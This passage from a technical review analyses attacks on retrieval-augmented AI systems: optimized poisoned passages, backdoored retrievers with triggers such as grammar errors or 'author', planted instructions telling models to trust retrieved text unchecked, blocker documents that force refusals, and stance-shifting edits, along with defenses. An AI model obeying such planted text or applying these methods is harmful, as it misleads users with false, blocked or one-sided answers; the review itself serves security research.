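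Similarity between the old and new questions does not fully explain the transfer. When the researchers inserted only the passage built for the training question closest to each new question, the success rate on the scientific papers fell from 76.1% to 25.2%. Much of the original success had come from passages built for other topics.

Passages crafted against one retriever almost always failed against another. Zhong and colleagues measured success rates under 0.5% between similar models and zero between different families, and Li and colleagues, who tested seven retrievers, found 0.0% for most pairings. The attacker therefore has to know which retriever the system uses, but may not need to know the questions. Li and colleagues also aimed planted passages at the centers of groups of passages from the corpus. They planted passages equal to 0.01% of two small collections (about one passage in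 a collection of 8,674 and six in a collection of 57,638) and reached the top 20 for over 80% of questions with both Contriever models. This version had little effect against DPR and a newer retriever, Dragon+.

### Why some embedding spaces are easier to attack

The main suspect is the length of the embeddings. A dot product grows with the length of the passage's vector as well as with its direction:

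f(q) · g(a) = |f(q)| × |g(a)| × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two vectors. Take two unrelated questions with the embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1). A planted passage halfway between them with length 1 has the embedding (0.71, 0.71) and scores 0.71 on both, so an honest passage that scores 0.9 on either question beats it. If the planted passage has length 2, its embedding is (1.41, 1.41), and no honest passage of length 1 can score higher on either question. Under the cosine, which ignores length, the planted passage would still score 0.71.

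Zhong and colleagues found that the passages optimized against Contriever had unusually long embeddings. When they capped the length of all passage embeddings at 1.75, the attack's retrieval success fell from 99.4% to 0.6%, while the retriever's ordinary accuracy fell from 56.7% to 53.4%. This is strong evidence that embedding length causes Contriever's weakness. They warn that a cap may work less well against attacks aimed at a narrower set of questions.

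Li and colleagues compared two retrievers in one of the small collections. Against Contriever, the planted passages' vectors had an average length of 8.51, five times the 1.69 of normal passages. Against Dragon+, they averaged 70.87, only 8% longer than the 65.65 of normal passages. Both retrievers use the dot product, as do DPR and ANCE, so the dot product alone does not make a retriever easy to attack. The encoder must also give strange text much longer vectors than normal text.

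In *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024) tested nine retrievers and concluded that those using the dot product are more vulnerable than those using the cosine. They also report that vulnerability correlates with anisotropy, the degree to which a model's embeddings crowd into one part of the space. One possible reason is that a single point in a crowded region is near many questions. But legitimate passages crowd into the same region, so this can't be the full explanation. A correlation across nine models also does not establish a cause.

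They also found Contriever abnormally vulnerable and object that researchers often test attacks on it. The objection also applies to attacks on single questions. Zhang and colleagues and Chang and colleagues both tested one-passage PoisonedRAG with Contriever, so their results may not carry over to more resistant retrievers.

### Improving the search

HotFlip tries swaps at one random position at a time, so it can waste trials by repeating them at a position where no swap helped. Su and colleagues propose Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent, which spreads the same number of trials over the whole passage. With 30 positions and 150 trials, it tests the five most promising tokens at every position and keeps the best swap. If none helps, it tries the next five at each position.

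With one planted passage, this raised retrieval success against ANCE from 65.68% to 80.92% on Natural Questions and from 76.16% to 93.60% on MS-MARCO. On the other four retrievers, the differences were mostly a few points, and HotFlip did slightly better against one of the DPR models on MS-MARCO.

The ANCE figures are much higher than the 1% in the earlier table because Su and colleagues tested on a random sample of 10,000 passages instead of millions. Such a sample contains few genuine passages that match any given question well, so a planted passage needs a much lower score to reach the top 20. The new search method beat HotFlip in these tests, but they don't show how well either would work at full scale. Against Contriever, even trying random swaps and keeping the best one each time reached 80% on Natural Questions.

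The original code compared the passage with a batch of questions one by one and took about four hours per passage on one graphics processor. In their reproduction, Li and colleagues compared it with the batch's average embedding, as the equation for m allows, which took 15 minutes. Success was about the same or higher on DPR and ANCE and a little lower on the two Contriever models. At that speed, 500 passages would take roughly five days on one processor instead of almost three months.

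Ben-Tov and Sharif point out a flaw in the earlier tests. The search produces a list of tokens, but an attacker can plant only text. When the system splits that text into tokens again, it often gets a different list, with a different embedding. Under this more realistic condition, the 2023 method sometimes did worse than pasting the question into the passage. With a retriever called GTR-T5, it reached the top ten for 27% of known questions, compared with 57% for pasting. The earlier success rates probably overstate what an outsider could achieve.

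Their own method, GASLITE, checks that the tokens survive this round trip, changes several tokens per step, and averages the gradient over many slightly altered versions of the passage. Each planted passage begins with the attacker's message, followed by 100 optimized tokens. They tested it on three kinds of target:

| What the attacker targets | Planted passages in 8.8 million | Result |
|---|---|---|
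| One known question | 1 | First place for every question tested, with all nine retrievers |
| Unseen questions about one subject, such as Harry Potter | 10 | Top ten for more than half of the questions on average, with six of nine retrievers |
| Unseen questions on any subject | 100 | Top ten for 5–20% of questions, with most retrievers |

For the middle row, the attack used half of the MS-MARCO questions on each of eight subjects and was tested on the other half. This is probably the most realistic of the three targets, since someone who wants to smear a public figure cares about all questions on that person and can't predict their wording. Newer and larger retrievers gave little protection. Qwen3-Embedding and GTE-ModernBERT were about as vulnerable as the original nine were on average, and Stella, with 1.5 billion parameters, was only slightly more robust.

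Ben-Tov and Sharif tested how much better an attack could get by putting the ideal vectors, which are the group centers, directly into the index without any text. On single subjects, GASLITE achieved most of what these vectors did. A better search for words would therefore add little there, and the attacker's main remaining option is to plant more passages.

### Gibberish displaces honest text but answers nothing

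The passages these searches produce are mostly strings of unrelated words. Zhong and colleagues' passage for questions about basketball contained "bulls" and "russell", the names of a team and a player, among words about cinematography and parades. A perplexity filter separates such text from Wikipedia almost perfectly.

Li, Eustratiadis, Lupart and Kanoulas (2025), in *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval*, get closer to normal text by changing embeddings instead of words. They first train a model to turn a document's token embeddings back into text, which it does with about 99% accuracy. They then take an existing document and train a small network to alter its embeddings with the loss

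loss = MSE − min(CE, 5)

MSE is the mean squared distance between the old and new embeddings, so a low value keeps the document's position in the ranking. CE rises as the new text shares fewer tokens with the original, and the cap of 5 stops this term from dominating. The attacker needs no questions. On Natural Questions, with the SimLM retriever, the resulting text had a perplexity of 231 and took about two minutes per document, compared with 8,022 and about ten minutes for HotFlip.

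Li, Lupart and colleagues describe their method and HotFlip as comparable in strength, but this depends on the measure. HotFlip reached the top ten more often on all six question sets, for instance 77% against 49% on Natural Questions. Their method transferred better to other retrievers on most sets. Retraining SimLM with their method's output as counterexamples cut the attack's success by only 7.9% in relative terms.

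Their documents are meant to be useless to the reader, which limits the whole approach. In a RAG system, a nonsense passage in the top five displaces a genuine one, and five of them would leave the model with no useful passages. But like the bare copies of the question that Zou and colleagues planted, they contain no claim for the model to repeat.

An attacker can include a chosen message in the passage, but this makes the passage less likely to be retrieved. Zhong and colleagues fixed a conspiracy slogan about chemtrails at the start of each passage and optimized the rest. Against Contriever, adding the slogan cut retrieval success from 84.2% to 11.7% when they used one passage, and from 98.1% to 59.6% when they used ten. Even if the passage ranks highly, the slogan doesn't answer a question about basketball, and a language model may ignore it. A single passage can't hold false answers to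 thousands of different questions, so the approach works better for a narrower aim, such as one false claim that bears on most questions about a person or product.

### Adding keyword search

Older search engines rank passages by the words they share with the question. The standard formula, BM25, gives more weight to rare words. When Zhong and colleagues attacked BM25 directly, they got passages such as the word "what" repeated 50 times, because a varied group of questions shares little besides common words. None of their 50 passages reached BM25's top 20 for any question, and neither did the passages built against Contriever.

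Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, tested whether mixing the two kinds of search protects a RAG system. The hybrid score of a document d for a question q is

score(q, d) = α × v(q, d) + (1 − α) × b(q, d)

where v is the embedding score and b the BM25 score, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1 for every question. The attack plants a pair of documents in a collection of 67,941 posts from a forum on computer security. One is mostly harmless text that leads towards the topic, and the other contains the harmful instructions. Both must reach the top five, which Thornton calls co-retrieval. With embeddings alone, 19 of 50 pairs managed it, or 38%. With α at 0.7, 0.5 or 0.3, none did.

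An attacker who knows about the keyword score can optimize for both at once. Thornton reports that this won back 20% to 44%, but that figure comes from a stricter measure, which also requires the documents to stay out of the results for harmless questions. The two measures give quite different pictures:

| Attack and retrieval | Both documents in the top five | Both in the top five, and rarely retrieved for harmless questions |
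|---|---|---|
| Embedding-only attack, embedding search | 38% | 6% |
| Embedding-only attack, hybrid search | 0% | 0% |
| Joint attack, hybrid search | 100% | 20–44% |

On both measures, the joint attack did better against hybrid search than the simpler attack did against embeddings alone. The rows are not exactly comparable, because Thornton ran the joint attack in a sample of only 2,000 documents, where success is easier. The defense also failed in one collection, a 2,000-document sample of Wikipedia articles. All 25 pairs reached the top five there at every value of α, although the system also retrieved them for most harmless questions.

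The drop to 0% also came against a fairly weak search, which tried five candidate swaps in each of 100 rounds, while the 2023 attack tried 100 in each of 5,000 rounds. Thornton recommends an α of 0.5 or less, but the joint attack succeeded most often at 0.3 (11 of 25 pairs) and least often at 0.7 (5 of 25). The simpler attack failed at all three α settings. Thornton did not measure how the mixture affects ordinary search quality.

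Hybrid search therefore looks useful against passages optimized only for embeddings, particularly those aimed at many questions. It probably does much less against black-box PoisonedRAG, because those passages open with a copy of the question and so contain all its keywords.

Thornton also put the planted pairs directly into the prompts of five models, in 15 scenarios each, and counted replies that contained usable attack instructions. The rate was 46.7% for GPT-5.3, 53.3% for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, 60.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 93.3% for Llama 4. One scenario changes a rate by almost 7 points, so only Llama 4 clearly differs from the others. The test used harmful instructions rather than false facts, but its models are more recent than those in the one-passage studies, and they still often passed on what the planted documents contained.

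## Laboratory attacks that stay dormant until a trigger appears

A passage that ranks highly for many unrelated questions is easy to notice because it keeps turning up. An attacker can avoid this with a trigger, a word or pattern in the question that activates an otherwise dormant attack. Some researchers have built a backdoor into the retriever, so that it fetches the attacker's passages for questions containing the trigger and behaves normally otherwise. Others have left the retriever unchanged and optimized the planted passage to be retrieved only for those questions.

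### Grammar errors as a trigger

*Whispers in Grammars* (Long, Deng et al., 2024) uses ordinary grammar mistakes as the trigger. The attacker alters some of the retriever's training data and later plants passages in the corpus, without directly changing the retriever's parameters.

They took DPR's training pairs and inserted errors into both the question and the passage in 20% of them. One altered question reads "Who starring in the movie Logan's Run?" The errors follow 27 types of mistake found in student essays. Each question keeps its correct passage, so a person checking the data would find sloppy English but no wrong answers. DPR's usual training loss, applied to an altered pair, is

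loss = −log [ exp(s(q\*, p\*)/τ) / Σ exp(s(q\*, k)/τ) ]

Here q\* and p\* are the question and passage with errors, s is the retrieval score, τ is a constant that sets how much score differences count, and the sum runs over the competing passages k. Training lowers the loss by raising the right pair's score relative to the competitors' scores. In an altered pair, the right passage always contains errors, while most competitors don't. The retriever can therefore lower the loss by moving ungrammatical questions closer to ungrammatical passages, whatever they are about.

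Long and colleagues then inserted errors into 10,000 random passages (0.048%) of the 21-million-passage Wikipedia corpus to represent the attacker's content. The table gives results for the top five passages.

| Question set | Correct passage retrieved, normal retriever | Correct passage retrieved, backdoored retriever | Planted passage retrieved, error-free questions | Planted passage retrieved, questions with errors |
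|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 68.5% | 67.4% | 0.5% | 18.9% |
| WebQuestions | 59.5% | 59.7% | 0.3% | 12.5% |
| CuratedTREC | 69.9% | 68.9% | 0.4% | 8.8% |
| TriviaQA | 70.5% | 71.1% | 0.8% | 41.9% |
| SQuAD | 33.5% | 34.1% | 1.5% | 52.2% |

The first two columns of figures cover error-free questions, where the backdoor lowers results by at most about one point. The last column shows the attack results, which measure only retrieval. The planted passages had nothing to do with the questions, so this design would spread advertising or abuse more easily than false answers. The table also has no control for the possibility that ungrammatical questions attract ungrammatical passages in a normal retriever too. In a smaller test with Contriever that included this control, the normal version retrieved a planted passage for ungrammatical questions 1.6% of the time and the backdoored version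 8.9%.

The attack depends heavily on a training choice that the attacker doesn't control. If the competing passages in training come from other questions in the same batch, some of them also contain errors, so errors no longer identify the right passage. With this method, the attack's success rate on WebQuestions was 3.5%. Developers also train with "hard negatives", clean passages that resemble the question but don't answer it, to make retrievers more accurate. When all the competing passages were hard negatives, the success rate rose to 59.9%, but the backdoored retriever also fetched planted passages for 14.5% of error-free questions, which an operator might well notice.

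### Rare strings and stock phrases

Cheng, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *TrojanRAG*, assume an attacker who trains the retriever himself and publishes it together with a text collection. In their loss, the attacker's passage takes the place of the correct one for triggered questions. The full objective adds one term for ordinary questions, which preserves normal behavior, and one for each trigger:

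R(θ) = R_clean(θ) + Σ R_trigger,i(θ)

where θ stands for the retriever's parameters. Some triggers are rare strings such as "cf", which the attacker types. Others are stock phrases such as "Can you tell me?", which users may type without knowing their effect. A language model writes passages that support the target answer. To make the association easier to learn, all triggered questions of one type share an answer, so that every "who" question might lead to "Jordan".

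They tested four models with about 7 billion parameters (Vicuna, LLaMA-2, ChatGLM and Gemma) on four question sets. On the stricter of their two matching measures, the systems gave the target answer 64% to 90% of the time when the triggers were rare strings and 61% to 90% when they were stock phrases. Without the backdoor, the rate was 1% to 10%, except for ChatGLM on Natural Questions, where it was an unexplained 57%. The rare-string version lowered each model's accuracy by 1 to 4 points on Natural Questions without triggers. On the other sets, accuracy rose in some cases and fell in others.

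### Suppressing a model's self-correction

These results come from models that mostly accept the passages they retrieve. In *DisarmRAG*, Dai, Ji and colleagues (2025) found that newer models often reject a planted claim if the system prompt asks them to check the passages and use real-world knowledge. Compared with a prompt that asked only for short answers, this prompt reduced black-box PoisonedRAG's success rate from 91% to 44% on GPT-4o mini and from 81% to 24% on DeepSeek R1. They call this self-correction. It presumably helps most on questions the model could answer without the passages, and much less on recent or private facts.

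Dai and colleagues plant false passages, as PoisonedRAG does, along with an instruction that tells the model to rely on the passages without checking them. The instruction makes the attack partly prompt injection. A normal retriever would not fetch the instruction, because it has nothing to do with the user's question. The researchers therefore edit the retriever to fetch it for questions chosen in advance, which act as the triggers.

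The edit adds a small correction to one of the retriever's weight matrices, ΔW = UVᵀ, where U and V have few columns, so the change is confined to a few directions. A second network learns to produce U and V by minimizing

loss = L_match + λ × L_stay

L_match falls as the embeddings of the question and the planted instruction get closer to each other than either is to those of similar decoys. L_stay sums (1 − old embedding · new embedding) over the chosen question and a similar one, so it penalizes moving either question's embedding. Training therefore favors moving the instruction's embedding towards the question's and leaving the question's where it was. No honest passage resembles the instruction, so moving its embedding affects little else.

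The attack succeeded 65% to 95% of the time across six models, including DeepSeek R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, two retrievers and three question sets. The paper's headline figure of over 90% holds for only some of these combinations. Earlier attacks succeeded 16% to 67% of the time in the same tests. Dai and colleagues counted a success only if the reply gave the target answer and left out the correct one, a stricter rule than most attack papers use. Editing one question lowered ordinary retrieval measures by at most 1.1 points with Contriever and by 2.3 to 3.5 points with GTE, a newer retriever. With 25 edited questions, the attack still succeeded 78% to 83% of the time.

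They also retested TrojanRAG on GPT-4o mini with a prompt that encourages self-correction. Its trigger filled the top five results with false passages, but the model gave the false answer only 41% to 42% of the time. PoisonedRAG, which doesn't tamper with the retriever, succeeded 39% to 48% of the time. Tampering with the retriever therefore adds little when the planted text would rank highly anyway, but it matters when a normal retriever would leave that text out.

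### A tampered retriever over an honest corpus

In *Backdoor in the Loop*, Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026) describe an attacker who supplies a tampered retriever but cannot add, edit or delete any document. They tested the attack in a system where a language model acts as a search agent, writing its own queries over several rounds. The system attaches the user's original question to every query, so a trigger in that question stays active in every round.

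The training data contained 27,500 clean examples and about 2,750 poisoned ones, and the triggers were "author", "how" and "##". In one version, the retriever learned to prefer irrelevant passages for triggered questions. Answer quality, measured by word overlap with the correct answer on a scale of 0 to 100, changed by less than 2 points on clean questions and fell by 19 to 31 points on triggered ones. Scores also fell by 14 to 35 points on 90 unmodified questions that happened to contain "author", so the attack worked even when nobody had deliberately inserted the trigger.

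Another version promoted a single existing document, an article on Pavia Cathedral. For triggered questions, the article appeared among the top three passages in every round of at least 99.8% of searches. An irrelevant article only takes up space in the results, but an attacker could instead promote an outdated or one-sided document if the corpus already contains one. A third version made the agent search for longer, raising the average number of rounds by 78% to 88% at the strongest setting, and also worsened its answers.

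### Passages that surface only for triggered questions

With an untouched retriever, all the work falls to the text. The simplest way to describe the aim is to extend the averaging argument used for passages that target many questions. Let m_t be the average embedding of questions with the trigger and m_c the average without it. The attacker looks for a passage a that scores high on one group and low on the other:

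maximize over a: (m_t − m_c) · g(a)

Suppose m_c is (1, 0) and the trigger moves the average to (0.6, 0.8). A passage with the embedding (0, 1) then scores 0.8 on average on triggered questions and 0 on the rest. If the trigger only moves the average to (0.98, 0.2), the same passage scores 0.2 and 0, which is unlikely to beat honest passages. If the passage's embedding has length 1, the gap between its two scores can't exceed the distance between the two averages. A good trigger, such as a distinctive name, therefore shifts the question's embedding a lot in a consistent direction. A common word like "the" would be almost useless.

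Xu and colleagues' survey places several attacks in this family. BadRAG ties planted passages to natural triggers, meaning words or subjects that could occur in an ordinary question. Phantom's passages contain malicious commands. AgentPoison plants records in an AI agent's memory, which the agent consults in later tasks, so they can affect its planning and actions as well as its answers.

Attacks that leave the retriever unmodified are easier to deliver, but the planted text must then get itself retrieved. Dai and colleagues tested this with an instruction unrelated to the question. HotFlip got it into the results for 34% of questions, and a method that writes more fluent text did so for 15%. GASLITE succeeded every time, but its text had a perplexity of 2,818, compared with 35 for normal text. When Dai and colleagues edited the retriever instead, it fetched a plainly worded instruction for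 96% to 100% of questions. These tests used known questions, and a dormant passage must also stay out of the results for all questions without the trigger. In a conceptual comparison, Dai and colleagues also judge that Phantom misleads models and is hard to spot but does not stop models from correcting themselves.

### Who could put a tampered retriever into a real system

| Attack | What activates it | What the attacker must control |
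|---|---|---|
| Long and colleagues | Grammar errors | A share of the training data, and passages in the corpus |
| TrojanRAG (Cheng and colleagues) | A rare string or stock phrase | The retriever's training, and passages in the corpus |
| DisarmRAG (Dai and colleagues) | Chosen questions | The retriever's parameters, and passages in the corpus |
| *Backdoor in the Loop* (Xu, Hua and Xiao) | A word such as "author" | The retriever's parameters |
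| BadRAG, Phantom, AgentPoison | A trigger in the question or task | Passages in the corpus or records in an agent's memory |

The attack is usually assumed to come through the supply chain. The attacker publishes a retriever on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and waits for someone to download it. Dai and colleagues make the fullest case for this scenario, citing an analysis in which text encoders account for over 45% of model downloads on the site. One popular encoder, bge-m3, has more than 355 fine-tuned variants and 67 compressed ones, many from third parties, and a Korean variant has over 85,000 downloads. The safetensors file format, a common safeguard, protects against hidden executable code but does not show whether someone has altered the weights. As a precedent they cite PoisonGPT, a demonstration in which a security company edited a text-generating model, not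 a retriever, and the model still passed standard tests with under 0.1% loss of accuracy.

This evidence makes the route plausible but doesn't show how often anyone has used it. A popular variant isn't suspect merely because a stranger uploaded it. The attacker also has to persuade operators to choose his variant over the original developer's version, and cannot easily control which operators do.

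Three of the attacks in the table work only if the operator who uses the compromised retriever also indexes the attacker's passages. That is feasible if the system searches the open web, or if the attacker supplies the text collection along with the retriever, as Cheng and colleagues assume. It is hard to achieve when a company downloads a public encoder to search its own files. *Backdoor in the Loop* avoids this requirement, but its attacker still uses knowledge of the corpus during training, so the attack suits public collections such as scientific papers better than private ones. Long and colleagues poison the training data, which avoids publishing a model, but they altered 20% of the Natural Questions training set, or nearly 12,000 pairs.

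### Why average accuracy hides a backdoor

If a share p of the test questions contains the trigger, the measured score is

score = (1 − p) × score on normal questions + p × score on triggered questions

In one sample of 1,000 TriviaQA questions, eight contained the word "author". With the E5 retriever, the backdoored system of Xu, Hua and Xiao scored 72.35 on normal questions and 46.71 on triggered ones. With "author" as the trigger, the overall score would be 0.992 × 72.35 + 0.008 × 46.71 = 72.14, less than a tenth of a point below the original retriever's 72.21, despite the 26-point drop on triggered questions. If the trigger is a rare string like "cf", probably no test question contains it, and the test can't detect the attack. Common triggers do more damage but are easier to find, so an attacker has a reason to choose one of intermediate frequency.

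Testing on several datasets can expose a cruder backdoor. When Dai and colleagues trained TrojanRAG on Natural Questions, ordinary retrieval improved on that dataset but got substantially worse on HotpotQA and MS-MARCO. The check needs a clean version for comparison, though, and a variant presented as an adaptation to Korean or to legal text is expected to differ from the original even without a backdoor.

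Retraining the downloaded model is a weak remedy. Xu, Hua and Xiao trained a backdoored E5 on clean data for five more rounds, and its score on triggered HotpotQA questions went from 25.6 to 25.5. Deleting 30% of the weights before the same training did no better. They also tried seven backdoor detectors. Five separated triggered from clean questions well, scoring 38 to 47 points above or below chance out of a possible 50, while the other two scored 11 and 21. Counting deviations in both directions overstates the detectors' usefulness, since an operator wouldn't know whether a high or a low score indicates a trigger. An attacker can also weaken these signals with a little extra training that leaves the attack in place.

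Rewording the question worked much better for Long and colleagues. After ChatGPT rewrote the ungrammatical questions, the share that retrieved a planted passage in the top five fell from 6.6% to 0.1% in a test on a reduced corpus. They consider this defense impractical because developers would have to anticipate the attack, but a system that rewrites questions for other reasons would also get the protection. The protection would fail where the original question accompanies the rewritten query, as in *Backdoor in the Loop*.

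Adding keyword search, which stopped passages optimized only for embeddings in Thornton's tests, did not stop DisarmRAG. With 70% of the weight on embeddings and 30% on keywords, its instruction still reached the top five results every time, and the attack succeeded on 90% of questions. The edited retriever gives the instruction such a high embedding score that it ranks near the top despite a low keyword score. A separate model that re-ranks the results could help if it comes from a trusted source, but Dai and colleagues also edited a re-ranker, raising its average score for the planted instruction from 0.000 to 0.999.

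A retriever's output may reveal that it has a backdoor. In the Pavia Cathedral experiment, the original retrievers never fetched the article, but the backdoored ones fetched it for 1.8% to 2.7% of clean questions, most of which presumably had nothing to do with cathedrals. An operator who counted how often each document appears in unrelated searches would have a reason to investigate. This would catch an attack that always promotes the same document, but would probably miss a document edited for a single question.

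## Laboratory attacks that cause refusals or one-sided answers

An attacker can benefit without making the system state a falsehood. A restaurant owner with bad reviews benefits if an assistant says it has no information about the food, and a campaign group benefits if answers about its cause favor its side. Both are hard to catch by fact-checking, because a refusal makes no claim to check and a one-sided answer can contain only true claims.

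### One document that stops an answer

*Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) showed that a single planted text, called a blocker document, can stop a system from answering a question it answered before. As in PoisonedRAG, the document's first part is a copy of the target question, but its second part makes the model decline to answer. The tested systems retrieved five passages, so the model usually still had four genuine ones, which might well contain the answer.

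The attacks aimed to make the assistant refuse for one of three stated reasons: the passages don't contain enough information, an answer might encourage harm, or an answer would spread false information. Assistants give refusals like these in normal use, so a user has little reason to suspect an attack.

They compared three ways to write the second part of the document. The simplest is prompt injection, a planted command that tells the model to disregard the other passages and decline to answer. In the second, as in PoisonedRAG, GPT-4-Turbo writes about 30 words meant to lead to the refusal. For a question about where a film was shot, it wrote that the details were hard to establish. The third is their own method, which doesn't use a command or have a language model write the text.

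That method starts with 50 exclamation marks. In each round, the attacker picks one position at random and tries 32 random tokens there. For each candidate, he puts the changed document into the corpus, asks the target question, and compares the embedding of the reply with that of the refusal he wants. He keeps the candidate whose reply is closest. He doesn't need to know anything about the retriever or the model, but the search took 160 rounds on average, or about 5,000 edits, each followed by a question. The attack is realistic only if the system re-indexes edited pages quickly and nobody notices the edits.

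Shafran and colleagues tested 100 questions each from Natural Questions and MS-MARCO on six open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, from the Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Vicuna and Mistral families. They counted only questions that the system answered before the attack, rightly or wrongly, and measured the share that it no longer answered afterward.

| How the blocker is written | Share of questions blocked | Main weakness |
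|---|---|---|
| Planted command | 5–90% | Fails on models that ignore commands in retrieved text |
| Text by GPT-4-Turbo | 1–53% | Mostly weaker than the other two |
| Optimized text | 28–73% | Unnatural text, and thousands of queries |

The planted command worked best when the refusal cited a lack of information. On Mistral with the Contriever retriever, for example, it blocked 82% of Natural Questions queries with that refusal but only 21% and 23% with the other two. In the same setup, the optimized documents blocked 34% to 45%, whichever refusal the attacker targeted. But these figures count any reply that fails to answer, and the search for optimized documents also stopped as soon as the system replied "I don't know", so a high score for the harm-based refusal doesn't mean that the system called the question harmful.

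The optimized documents rarely worked on models they were not built for, succeeding 0% to 19% of the time among the six models and 0% to 13% on eight larger ones, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the researchers optimized directly against three commercial models, they blocked three of ten questions on GPT-4o mini, one on GPT-4o and three on Gemini 1.5 Flash. Ten questions are too few to tell whether larger models resist better. Rewording the question also cut success to between 2% and 16% on the original six models, although the blocking document was usually still among the top five retrieved documents.

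Shafran and colleagues concede that their optimized documents "are easy to detect", with an average perplexity of 291, compared with 16 for genuine passages. The other two kinds of blocker read like normal text, so a perplexity filter would not catch them, but they have the weaknesses listed in the table. The researchers leave open whether anyone can write a blocker that contains no command, looks natural and still works well.

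They also found that some models with better safety scores were easier to block. Llama 2 7B ranked most trustworthy on one safety benchmark but was the most vulnerable of the six models to optimized blockers. A model trained to decline doubtful requests may well be easier to push into declining harmless ones, but the safety ranking compares only three models and uses a different variant of one of them.

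### Adapting one document to a reasoning model

Feedback from the system also helps an attacker who wants a false answer. *AdversarialCoT* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses it against reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The attacker first asks a few questions and notes how the model typically opens its reasoning, moves between pieces of evidence and reaches a conclusion. Another language model, Kimi K2, then writes a document that argues for the target answer in the same pattern. If the system doesn't retrieve the document, Kimi K2 makes it more relevant to the question. If the system retrieves it but the target model rejects it, Kimi K2 identifies the decisive evidence in the model's reasoning and adds an argument against it. Kimi K2 revises the document up to three times.

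With one document per question, the final version succeeded on 52% to 80% of questions across DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and GLM4.5 and three question sets, compared with 21% to 47% before the revisions. (The final rate of 59% for GLM4.5 on MS-MARCO doesn't match its components, which multiply to 52%.) These figures are attack success rates, although Song and colleagues describe the result as a loss of reasoning accuracy.

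The revisions seem to matter more than the imitation of reasoning. On a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, the unrevised document succeeded on 56% of questions and a single PoisonedRAG passage on 51%. On an ordinary model of the same size, the unrevised document succeeded on 53% and the PoisonedRAG passage on 58%. Revision raised the new attack's success rate to 74% on the reasoning model and 72% on the ordinary one, but the researchers didn't revise the PoisonedRAG passages in the same way, so the comparison favors their method. Their attacker also sees the model's reasoning and the retrieved documents, and would have much less information if a system hid both.

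### Raising the documents of one side

On a contested question, such as whether abortion should be legal, an attacker can make the retriever favor existing documents on one side, so he may not have to write new arguments. In *FlippedRAG*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) have no access to the retriever, so they first build a substitute.

They ask the system to copy out the passages it has retrieved, which shows them what the hidden retriever ranks highly. They use these passages as positive examples and lower-ranked or random ones as negative examples to train a surrogate, a public ranking model that learns to make the same choices. For each question q, training minimizes

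loss = −log [ R(q, d⁺) / (R(q, d⁺) + Σ R(q, d⁻)) ]

where R is the surrogate's relevance score, d⁺ is a passage that the system retrieved and the sum runs over the negative examples d⁻. If the surrogate gives the retrieved passage a score of 3 and two others a score of 1 each, the loss is −log(3/5), or about 0.51. Raising the first score or lowering the others brings it closer to zero. After training, the surrogate's ten highest-ranked passages overlapped with the real retriever's by 57% to 63%.

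The attacker can read the surrogate's parameters, so he can use them to write a short string T of about 15 tokens and put it at the start of a document d that already takes the side he wants. The search maximizes

S(q, T) + λ₁ × log P(T) + λ₂ × F(d, T)

S is the surrogate's relevance score. P(T) is the probability that a language model gives to the string, so this term rewards fluent wording. F measures how naturally the document follows the string, and the weights λ₁ and λ₂ lie between 0 and 1.

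Chen and colleagues tested 30 topics from ProCon.org, a website that collects arguments for and against public policies, in a corpus of about 500,000 documents. They altered three to ten documents per topic, and the system retrieved three. A separate language model, Qwen2.5-72B, scored each answer 0 for opposing, 1 for neutral or 2 for supporting. The researchers counted an attack as successful when the answer moved towards the attacker's side. An answer that already fully supports that side can't move further, so even a perfect attack could score below 100%.

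The success rate was 30% to 57% across four retrievers and three answering models (Llama 3, Mixtral and Vicuna). Answers moved 0.23 to 0.70 points on average towards the attacker's position. When the researchers asked the unpoisoned system the same questions twice, 7% to 10% of answers counted as successes by chance, and the average moved by no more than 0.07, so the attack's effect is well above chance variation. But each topic accounts for more than three percentage points of the success rate, and for one setting the paper reports 53% in one place and 63% in another.

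Training the surrogate on the target system's choices added 7 to 20 percentage points, or two to six topics out of 30. A version of PoisonedRAG adapted to opinions, which copies the question into the document, did about as well without a surrogate, scoring 57% for supporting answers and 67% for opposing ones. FlippedRAG's main advantage is that its documents look less like keyword spam, which matters for the filters covered later.

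### From one question to a whole topic

People usually ask more than one question about a subject that interests them, so the attack in *Topic-FlipRAG* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) targets all the questions someone might ask on a topic. The researchers had GPT-4o act as a user and write 40 questions for each topic from ProCon.org, then removed near-duplicates.

The attack first uses GPT-4o mini to list the points that matter across all the questions and add any that the document omits. This edit may change no more than 20% of the text and must preserve the document's stance. The attack then uses a search like the one in FlippedRAG to find and add a string of ten tokens that maximizes the document's average relevance over all the questions. Zhong and colleagues used the same averaging, which is applied here to the questions on one topic.

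To make the test harder, Gong and colleagues altered the five documents on the desired side that were least relevant to the topic. The share of the top three passages that took that side still rose by 16 to 26 percentage points in three retrievers whose parameters they had not used.

The paper's main result is an average stance change of about 0.5 on the same scale of 0 to 2, counting changes in either direction. Unpoisoned systems also score above zero on this measure, because their answers vary between runs. If two of ten answers move one step towards support and two move one step towards opposition, the average movement is 0, but the average size of the movement is 0.4. Clean runs in the study differed by 0.24 to 0.25. Subtracting that leaves about 0.25 for the attack, equivalent to one answer in four moving by one step. The adapted PoisonedRAG achieved 0.09 to 0.14. These results come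 from Llama 3.1 8B and a small Qwen 2.5 model. Because the measure ignores direction, it can't show how many of the extra movements went the way the attacker wanted.

### Why attack success rate fits poorly

The attack success rate counts replies that contain one target answer, so it doesn't suit refusals, which have no fixed wording. In one blocker experiment, Llama 2 replied at length that the passages didn't give the number of seasons of a television series. The embedding of this reply had a similarity of 0.34 to the refusal the attacker wanted and 0.78 to the system's answer before the attack. Measured by similarity, the attack failed, although the user got no answer. Shafran and colleagues therefore had GPT-4-Turbo judge whether each reply answered the question. They also left out questions that the system refused even without the attack, which would otherwise have counted as successes.

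One-sided answers are harder to count because no target string exists and the change is a matter of degree. A success rate would count a move from neutral to support the same as a move from opposition to support, although the second is twice as large. Answers to contested questions also vary from run to run, so a single before-and-after comparison can't separate the attack's effect from chance. A better measure is the average stance on a common scale, with opposition negative and support positive, compared with repeated runs without the poisoned text. This measure still depends on the language model that labels the answers.

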